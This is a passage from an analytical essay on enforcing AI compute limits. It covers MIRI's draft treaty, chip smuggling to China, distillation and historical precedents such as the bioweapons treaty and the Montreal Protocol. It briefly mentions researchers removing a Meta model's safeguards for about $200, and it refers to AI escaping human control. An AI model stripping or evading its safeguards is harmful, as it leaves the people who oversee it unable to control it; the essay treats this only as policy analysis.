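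- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

People could keep using existing models, but the limit on new ones is very strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1 with about four times the permitted compute, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120B with about five times the permitted amount. Both are open-weight models that were already behind the frontier in 2025.

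The limit of 16 chips supports the limits on training. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. But the compute needed for a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year as researchers find better methods. If this continues for four more years, a developer would need only 1/81 of the compute, and 16 chips could produce in about three weeks what now takes them five years.

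MIRI therefore wants to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or that would undermine the monitoring. According to the draft, the alternative would eventually be to monitor ordinary people's computers. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal. Inspectors would interview researchers, rely on whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used only approved methods.

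Policing research is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a new idea needs no building or power supply. MIRI replies that few people can do the relevant research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Their small number helps as long as people do most of the research, but AI already does a growing share.

Critics object that states would sign and then cheat, and the draft assumes that they will try. Each side would use supply-chain records, electricity data, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and its own spies, so that neither had to trust the other's declarations. If four independent methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a secret project, at least one would succeed about 94% of the time. Real methods are not fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a cheating state would still have to evade all of them.

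Detection also has to be quick. The hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would take 290 days to reach California's threshold but only three to pass MIRI's. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the military affairs site War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) points out that a system gives no warning if it finds a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model. To stop a cluster of this size, MIRI's inspectors would have to find the chips before anyone switched them on.

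Once a violation is known, the draft treaty relies on sanctions, visa bans and, if those fail, unspecified action to disrupt the project. It would also restrict chip sales to countries outside the treaty. MIRI admits that it is hard to predict how well this would work and that governments do not yet have the political will to try it. It argues that leaders who came to believe there was a 10% risk of extinction would enforce the treaty vigorously. This is plausible, but the leaders of a country that cheated would presumably not share that belief, and threatening to destroy a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start a war.

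The draft may also be going out of date. It focuses on training, and concedes that governments would need more invasive controls on running models if someone had already built an AI system that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. If the recursive self-improvement that worried Amodei has gone far enough, a ban on large training runs would no longer be enough on its own.

### The test from chip smuggling

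The American effort to keep advanced chips out of China is the closest thing to a large trial of compute enforcement. The Commerce Department introduced broad controls in October 2022 and tightened them in 2023 and 2024. The controls are meant to slow a rival, not to make AI safer, but officials face many of the tasks they would face under a safety treaty. Enforcement is harder in one respect than it would be under a treaty, because China has not agreed to the controls and reselling the chips is legal there.

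*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop restricted buyers from getting equivalent computing power elsewhere. The controls themselves don't give officials any of these abilities.

Smugglers have exploited the gap on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute, 3% of the world's, and roughly what Musk's xAI had at the time.

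Epoch AI used two methods to reach this figure. It added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It also estimated the number of sellers in China and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000.

Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The rough agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because ChinaTalk's figure builds on CNAS's and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of all smuggling, but it considers anything from 10%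 to 80% possible.

Trade records also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities, many with ties to the defence industry. It counted only 56 chips, but says its figures almost certainly understate the problem.

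### Arrests and deterrence

Prosecutors have become more active. In the largest case, the Justice Department accused employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China, according to Epoch AI. In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company for allegedly smuggling another $300 million worth of servers to China (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). Faisal (2026) counted eleven people charged and two guilty pleas in four cases filed over the past year or so (*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*). Most of these allegations have not yet gone to trial.

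The cases show that investigators can find large operations, although usually after the chips have gone. Finding them late may still deter others, since catching a regular smuggler tends to expose earlier shipments. But Epoch AI reports that smuggled hardware can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler might gain $50 million to $100 million on a $100 million purchase, before expenses. If a quarter of such smugglers faced punishment, a fine alone would have to exceed $200 million to $400 million to make the business unprofitable, so prison sentences probably matter more than fines.

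Other countries have started to help. Under pressure from Washington, Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025, and it recently intercepted a suspicious $12.2 million shipment of servers, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That is small compared with Juniewicz's gap of more than $3 billion. The Commerce Department has also said it will require licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, with some exceptions, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

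### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

A rule can slow its target even if it is sometimes evaded. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made there. Huawei's Horinger site has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China cannot quickly make up the difference with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei lacks the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until 2030.

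The controls are only part of the reason for this gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably buy fewer chips even without the controls. But Chinese buyers pay smugglers up to double the normal price, which suggests that they want many more chips than they can get legally.

The effect on the models is smaller. The United States has about seven times China's share of compute, yet Amodei estimates that its models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. One reason is that Chinese developers adapted. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the early controls, and how developers turned to models that need less compute. Chinese-made chips now run some popular models and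 have begun to train others, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*.

This adaptation may have weakened compute rules generally. If a chip shortage leads researchers to find ways to train models with less compute, and they publish the results, developers everywhere can train more capable models while staying below any fixed compute threshold.

Much of the remaining access is legal. Chinese companies may generally rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate that China has access to 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including these rentals. The US government can also relax its rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the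 earliest. Those exports would be several times Epoch AI's estimate of the total smuggled by the end of 2025.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation is another reason Chinese models are closer to the frontier than you would expect from their compute. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, and so gets some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without paying for it. Developers routinely distil their own models to make small, cheap versions.

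In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says the companies collected billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from millions of exchanges with models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

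China's foreign ministry dismissed this as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. The agencies also call distillation legitimate and useful, but they object to its scale and to how the companies allegedly breached the American companies' terms of use to get access.

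People disagree about how much distillation helped. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more likely. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so billions of tokens from another model cannot replace the first stage of training. They can still be very valuable in the later stages, when a model learns to reason and answer.

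Distillation can make a model more capable than a regulator would expect from its training compute. A simple compute threshold counts the operations used to train the new model but not those used to train its teacher. Chip controls do not help, because the expensive training has already taken place in an American data centre. The companies that sell access to the teacher are better placed to stop distillation, but they have to avoid turning away too many honest customers.

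### Whom a compute rule misses

Chip controls have no effect on models that are already public. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that they may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that the controls restrict China's hardware while Chinese open-weight models compete freely around the world.

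Malicious users benefit most from this, because adapting a model takes little computing. In the experiment described earlier, researchers spent about $200 to remove a Meta model's safeguards. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, $200 pays for roughly 1.4 × 10^20 operations, about one seventieth of the level at which even MIRI's treaty would begin monitoring. A threshold low enough to cover such work would also cover many students and small businesses.

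Running a model can matter as much as training it. Daley notes that developers can now add new abilities by letting a model reason for longer over each answer, so there is no new training run to declare. A government could limit this practice by monitoring how much computing power people use to run models, but that would affect far more people than a limit on training.

| Bad actor | What a compute rule can do | What it leaves to other measures |
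|---|---|---|
| Reckless company training frontier models at home | Find and stop most large projects | Judging whether its safety work is any good |
| Reckless company or rival state that depends on imported chips | Slow it down and make it pay more | Smuggling, rented chips and distillation |
| Rival state that makes its own chips | Little without a treaty and inspections | Diplomacy and intelligence |
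| Small group training from scratch | Keep it well below the frontier, for now | Falling training costs |
| Malicious user adapting an open-weight model | Almost nothing | Limits on release beforehand, defences and ordinary criminal law |

The futility objection is therefore mostly wrong about the first row, though it is right about the last. A compute rule can still indirectly help against malicious users if it stops a reckless company from training and publishing a more dangerous model that they could adapt. That benefit lasts only until someone the rule doesn't cover publishes a similar model.

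### What strong enforcement costs

Enforcement can do harm when officials act in a hurry. The June 2026 export directive on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models also covered foreigners working legally in the United States. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Enforcement can also harm innocent third countries. According to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026), bankers in Malaysia said about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled while the country waited to see whether Washington would impose new chip controls.

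Inspections could also expose national secrets, because the same data centre may serve a chatbot, a weapons programme and an intelligence agency. An inspector checking whether a training run is legal could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where it is vulnerable. Daley argues that this creates a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians on the other side use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI makes the problem worse because it can extract secrets from records that look harmless.

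Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre is meant to break this circle by releasing only the result of each test. Daley supports the same aim, but considers it unproven that any such system could keep its secrets from a hostile state. He suggests a smaller agreement, in which the two countries would declare large training runs to each other but not have to limit them. This would require less proof and give each side some warning. But a government that expected a short lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to give its rival that warning.

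MIRI's treaty would extend far beyond data centres to tracking researchers and restricting what they may study. MIRI admits that a government could abuse these powers, and proposes narrow legal authority, transparency and international control as safeguards. It also argues that the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. That is a serious danger, but MIRI thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon be able to build a superintelligence that obeys. Its stronger argument is the risk of human extinction, and people who consider that risk remote have good reason to reject the surveillance.

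Less ambitious rules need much less monitoring. To enforce a testing law on its own frontier developers, a government needs access to a few companies' records, models and staff, and inspectors who understand them, but it does not need to track every chip or question every researcher.

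## What happened when other dangerous technologies were restricted?

No government has yet enforced a strict AI rule against a determined violator. But governments and scientists have put strict rules on germ weapons, nuclear bombs, ozone-destroying gases, old forests and altered genes, and in every case somebody broke the rule or found a way round it. These cases give better evidence than a formal model does of how a ban affects those who ignore it, though each differs from AI in important ways.

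### A weapons treaty without inspectors

In July 1969, Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, and President Nixon ended the American programme that November. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It forbids them to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. A government could therefore sign the treaty without ever letting foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

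At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its leaders approved a huge expansion of a biological weapons programme that dated from 1928. Part of it operated through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian biotechnology. The whole programme had 40 to 50 facilities, including reserve factories that together could have started making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes it as by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind.

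The treaty had been in force for 14 years when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. American and British officials then pressed Moscow to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised access to the military laboratories, but Russian negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996.

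The Soviet Union decided to expand its biological weapons programme before it signed the treaty, which suggests that the treaty was not the main cause. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) lists six factors behind the decision, most of them unrelated to the treaty. The old programme was doing so badly in the late 1960s that the military considered closing it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money for genetic engineering, in which his country was far behind, and saw that the army was the quickest way to get it. He supposedly said that the party would pay for one weapon but not for ten medicines. The generals tended to copy any new American technology, and they were also planning for a possible war with China.

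The treaty is relevant to the sixth factor, that the programme could probably stay secret. Soviet leaders knew in 1971 that a treaty was coming and that it would have no inspectors. If they cheated, they could expect to have weapons that their rivals had given up and would not be prepared for. So the treaty may have made cheating more attractive, even though Soviet leaders already wanted the weapons. It also made the programme more secretive. Zilinskas reports that the programme was classified more highly than even the nuclear programme because it was about to become illegal.

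Secrecy can make dangerous technologies less safe. In 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They had a strong reason to lie, since the truth would have exposed a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. But the authorities had also concealed an accident before the treaty came into force, when smallpox virus escaped from a test site in the Aral Sea and killed several people. The treaty probably strengthened a habit of secrecy that the Soviet Union already had.

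American restraint did not reassure the Soviets. Former Soviet weapons scientists recalled the KGB, the Soviet security service, telling them in briefings that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. The FBI and the US Army had encouraged this belief, apparently without the White House knowing. For more than a year after Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the American programme had gone underground.

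Historians are unsure how much damage this did. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. But Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a history he wrote with Zilinskas, which suggests that a false belief in an American anthrax programme may have led to the "massive expansion" of the Soviet one. Both could be right if the belief affected how much anthrax the Soviet Union made but not whether it broke the treaty. Inspections might have corrected the mistake by letting Soviet visitors see that the American factories had closed.

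This treaty was unusually hard to check because a weapons laboratory can look very much like a vaccine plant. A frontier AI programme on the scale of Biopreparat would be easier to notice because of the chips and power it needs. Adapting an existing model for cyberattacks is more like developing biological weapons in secret, because it needs little equipment and a state could use an ordinary software company as cover.

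### Did the nuclear treaty stop anyone?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 included inspections from the start. States without nuclear weapons promise never to make them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. The five countries that already had the bomb could keep it. In the treaty's first 50 years, only North Korea left, and no country built a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* In 1963, President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts only four besides the original five.

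The treaty's apparently excellent record doesn't prove that it worked, because the states most likely to keep the promise were also the most likely to make it. In a hypothetical example, 90 states have little interest in nuclear weapons and ten have a strong interest. Without a treaty, 2% of the first group and 40% of the second would try to build a bomb. If only the 90 join a treaty, members will be 20 times less likely than outsiders to try, even if the treaty has no effect.

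The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how willing each state was to accept such commitments from its record of joining other treaties, and adjusted for this when comparing NPT members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, so Fuhrmann and Lupu concluded that the treaty had helped limit the weapons' spread.

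This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but a government's willingness to sign treaties in general may reveal little about whether it secretly wants a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu also summarized 13 statistical studies of the treaty, which had varied results. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* raises the possibility that statistics can't settle the question. Almost every country has joined, which leaves few outsiders for comparison, and those few are unusual. India, Pakistan and Israel each had a military rival, and so a reason to want the bomb with or without a treaty.

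The treaty could plausibly have helped. Inspections help a government learn whether its neighbours are building a bomb, so it has less reason to build one out of fear. They also make cheating more expensive, because a cheater has to duplicate in secret what it could otherwise do in the open.

Some members cheated anyway. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon before the 1991 Gulf War while inspectors were regularly visiting its declared sites. Inspections at the time focused on declared sites, and Baker notes that they repeatedly missed secret ones, although every programme they missed ended or was discovered before it produced a weapon. Governments responded to Iraq's near miss by strengthening the system. Under the newer agreements, inspectors can visit undeclared sites much more easily, often after a tip from a national intelligence agency. Baker found no known major failure of this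 stronger version up to 2023.

There is little evidence that the NPT itself made Iraq more dangerous, but an attack on Iraq's nuclear programme may have. In 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which was subject to international inspection. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb without a firm plan, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme with much more support. An AI treaty that relies on destroying or disabling data centres could have a similar effect, because governments that expect attacks on inspected sites have a reason to build hidden ones.

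Nuclear material is also easier to control than computing power. Uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and give off radiation, and getting them in a form that will explode is the hardest part of making a bomb, but AI chips have many legal uses. The amount of plutonium needed for a simple bomb has changed little since 1945, whereas the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls every year.

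### Illegal gas from eastern China

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Rich countries stopped making most of these chemicals in the 1990s, and developing countries had until 2010 to stop making one group of them, CFCs. Rich countries paid into a fund that helped factories in poorer countries switch to substitutes. One of the banned gases was CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam.

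In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual world emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly 25%, since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so somebody was probably making the gas illegally. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from a South Korean island and a Japanese island to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China. Annual emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

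The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11. CFC-11 was cheaper than the usual legal substitute, which was becoming scarce because the Montreal Protocol also required countries to phase it out. Restricting the substitute had therefore made it more tempting to break the ban on CFC-11. Legislators could make a similar mistake with AI if they restricted dangerous systems and also made the safer alternatives expensive.

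But the factories behaved no worse than they would have without the Protocol, since they could then have used as much CFC-11 as they liked. The illegal increase was about 4% of the late-1980s peak in world emissions of the gas, which was around 350,000 tonnes a year.

China inspected factories and closed illegal producers after the findings came out. According to a second study by Montzka and colleagues, world emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average. Most of the remaining emissions came from old foam and equipment. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had dropped to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, 10,000 tonnes below the 2014–2017 average. They thought the quick response had probably prevented any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

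The violators were caught because the gas they produced drifted into other countries, where scientists could measure it without China's permission. An illegal AI training run releases nothing so distinctive, and from outside it looks like any other work in a data centre. The Protocol could also work with slow detection, because the ozone layer thins gradually and a few years of extra emissions do limited damage.

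### The landowners who logged early

The most direct measurement of a perverse incentive comes from the US Endangered Species Act of 1973. The Act forbids landowners to damage an endangered species' habitat, but only if the species lives on their land. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, so an owner can legally avoid the restriction by cutting the trees before any woodpeckers arrive. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) cites estimates that protecting one colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in timber.

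In the economists' model, an owner should log early if the chance of restriction, multiplied by the money the restriction would cost, is greater than the cost of logging too soon. Suppose there is a 20% chance that woodpeckers will move in and a 50% chance that officials will then find them, so the chance of restriction is 10%. If a restriction would cost $100,000, the owner gains from logging early whenever that costs less than $10,000. If officials become certain to find the birds, the threshold rises to $20,000, so better enforcement can lead more owners to log early and destroy more habitat.

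To test this, Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina. Surveyors visited each plot in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90, by which time owners had harvested 385 of them. The researchers counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot. They compared plots that had many colonies nearby with plots that had few, allowing for the age and species of the trees, the quality of the site, the type of owner and, in most versions, the value of the timber.

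| Age of the pines | Chance of harvest with no colonies within 15 miles | Chance of harvest with 171 colonies within 15 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 27.8% | 33.8% |
| 50 years | 44.1% | 50.9% |
| 70 years | 61.5% | 67.8% |

The 171 colonies are the average for the Sandhills, the region where the birds are most common. Having many woodpeckers in the area rather than few also lowered the average age of harvest by about two and a half to three years. The effects were statistically significant for colonies within 10 and 15 miles but not within 5, perhaps because some plots very close to the birds were already restricted.

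Most landowners probably changed nothing, but a few made large changes. Ben Cone, who owned 7,200 acres, cut his pines at 40 years old instead of 80 to avoid attracting more woodpeckers.

Lueck and Michael estimated that early logging removed 4,125 to 13,318 acres of suitable pine in the Sandhills, or about 2% to 6% of the private total, which could have supported 21 to 67 colonies under ideal conditions. The higher number is close to the 84 colonies that lived on private land there in the early 1980s. But the Act also stopped owners from cutting down trees where woodpeckers already lived, and Lueck and Michael could not tell how many colonies that saved. Their study therefore shows that the perverse incentive existed, but not that the law did more harm than good.

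Other evidence suggests that people rush to beat land-use rules. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006) found in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* that landowners in a proposed habitat for a small owl near Tucson, Arizona, developed their land about a year earlier. When North Carolina officials proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, owners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount in a few months of 1999.

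The government later reduced the woodpecker problem without abandoning the law by introducing Safe Harbor agreements in the Sandhills in 1995. Officials count the birds on a property, and the owner agrees to maintain at least that number. If more arrive, the owner may cut down the extra habitat after giving 60 days' notice, according to News From The States. Owners therefore no longer have a reason to keep new birds away.

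In a follow-up draft, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early logging among 530 landowners between 1993 and 1997. This may be because enforcement was softer in those years, or because the data were less detailed than in the first study. The Interior Department says that 459 landowners have since put about 2.5 million acres under Safe Harbor agreements. Doyle (2024) reports in *Feds move red-cockaded woodpecker closer to recovery* that the number of woodpecker groups has grown from about 1,500 in the 1970s to about 7,800. Many of the birds live on public land, so Safe Harbor can explain only part of the increase.

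The agreements also depend on the threat of legal restrictions. A critic quoted by News From The States warned that if the government stopped treating habitat destruction as harm to a species, owners could cut down the trees and would have no need to enrol.

In the Sandhills, early logging removed at most a few per cent of the habitat. A rush to release AI models before a rule took effect could do much more damage, because a single dangerous open-weight model would be available to everyone.

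### Seven months without some experiments

Scientists have also restricted their own research. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer.

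No law backed the request for a pause, but scientists appear to have followed it. In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that depended on the risk. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would stay on hold. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into official guidelines in 1976, and began to relax them in 1979 as the feared accidents did not happen.

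A few researchers later broke the guidelines. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, that was racing a rival group to clone the insulin gene used bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet approved for such work. The team said it had destroyed the results and repeated the experiment with approved material. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. He lost research funding when this became known. His case is a small example of a researcher going abroad to escape a rule, and it shows that a funder at home can still punish him.

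The Soviet weapons programme was a much worse actor, and Berg's letter had no power over it. Scientists who followed the letter stopped giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, while the Soviet programme, according to Zilinskas, made plague bacteria resistant to common antibiotics. The pause did not provoke the Soviet leaders, who had made their decision about three years before the letter, and it was too short to give them much of a lead. It did nothing to stop the Soviet programme, but it still produced safety rules for thousands of other laboratories.

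The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments was relatively easy to keep. It covered only a few types of experiment and would last only until a meeting the organisers had already planned. Most of the researchers depended on public grants and on journals that could refuse their papers. There was also hardly any industry yet. Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. AI companies, by contrast, have investors and customers who expect new models, and they can do their most important work without publishing it.

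### The gene-edited twins

Scientists later tried to hold back a more powerful technique without formally banning it. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it possible to change a human embryo's DNA in ways that the child would pass on. At an international summit in 2015, the organisers said it would be "irresponsible" to create babies this way until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. Chinese guidelines from 2003 also forbade implanting such embryos but set no criminal penalty.

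In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. Just before the announcement, the journalist Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* had exposed the project after finding documents in a Chinese register of medical trials. Several American scientists had known of He's plans and some had told him not to proceed, but none of them had stopped him or alerted the public.

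The norm probably made He more secretive. A Chinese court found that his team had forged an ethics approval, and the secrecy kept away experts who could have told him that the work was poor. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation he was aiming for, and they may have differed from cell to cell in the twins. But without the norm, He could have worked openly, and other doctors might have copied him. Any judgment of the norm has to weigh greater secrecy in one project against an unknowable number of projects that never began.

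After He Jiankui broke the rules by implanting edited embryos, the rules became tougher, at least at first. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019 and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. In 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium, which would have replaced a vague warning with a clear rule. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist who said in 2019 that he also wanted to edit embryos, is not known to have implanted any.

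Since then, investors have put pressure on the norm. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that an American start-up called Preventive had raised $30 million to research embryo editing and had looked into working in countries that allow it, such as the United Arab Emirates. The company said it would not try to create a baby unless research showed the technique was safe. The threat of prison in China may deter doctors there but does little to deter a company that can choose where to work.

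He Jiankui needed a small team and a modest budget, so he is more like someone who adapts an open-weight model than like a frontier developer. Authorities are likely to learn about either embryo editing or model adaptation after it is irreversible. But people can copy an AI model millions of times, whereas each edited embryo requires a clinic and willing parents.

### What separated the successes from the failures

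Six cases are too few for statistical analysis, and they leave out any violators who have never been caught. But differences between the cases seem to explain the results.

| Rule | How outsiders could discover a violation | What obeying cost | Did the rule make violators more dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Mostly through defectors and spies | Giving up a weapon without proof that rivals had done so | It increased secrecy, but the decision to expand came first |
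| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspections, which improved after Iraq | Giving up the bomb | Little evidence of it, though the Osirak attack may have |
| Montreal Protocol | Measuring the air in other countries | Fairly little, because there were substitutes | No |
| Endangered Species Act | Finding the birds, but early logging was legal | Up to $200,000 per colony | Yes, before Safe Harbor |
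| Recombinant DNA pause | Publications and colleagues | A few months of some research | No sign of it |
| Norm against editing babies | A trial register and a journalist, too late | Little for most scientists | It probably increased secrecy |

The clearest difference between these cases is whether somebody outside the violator's control could find the evidence. Illegal CFC-11 production was falling within about a year of the first scientific report, whereas the Soviet programme lasted 14 years under the treaty before a senior insider revealed it. This supports setting up AI inspections before a strict treaty takes effect. The nuclear inspectors improved after failing in Iraq, but they had the chance only because Iraq had not finished its bomb.

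Detecting violations is not enough if people can gain by acting before the rule applies. Because officials could find woodpeckers, some landowners made sure there were none on their land. Safe Harbor addressed that incentive by promising owners that they would not be worse off if the birds came. The lower penalties proposed for AI companies that report their own violations rest on a similar idea. A law could also promise that such a company can keep selling its existing products while it fixes the problem. That promise would be reckless if the system might escape human control, but reasonable for most lesser faults.

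Whether people obey a restriction also depends on what they have to give up. Foam makers had substitutes and a fund to help pay for them, and most biologists lost only a few months on some of their research. The Soviet generals wanted the weapons themselves, so no substitute would have satisfied them. AI companies required to test their models would be more like the foam makers, while a government facing a permanent ban on superintelligence would be more like the generals, at least if it believed superintelligence would let it dominate its rivals.

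There was also time to recover when each of the six rules was broken. The ozone layer could withstand several years of illegal gas emissions, the Soviet Union never used its germ weapons in a war, and the woodpeckers survived the early logging. There might be no time to recover from a broken ban on superintelligence, because one successful violation could be the disaster the ban was meant to prevent.

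## Can precautionary rules build consensus, and is that worth their costs?

Some of those six restrictions helped people agree even though some parties broke them. The pause on recombinant DNA, for example, led civilian laboratories to adopt common precautions. Supporters of precautionary AI rules hope that a rule bad actors ignore can similarly persuade everyone else to accept limits and later to pass better ones. This could work for companies that want to be careful but don't want to be the only ones. There is much less evidence that it works on rival governments.

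### Whose agreement matters

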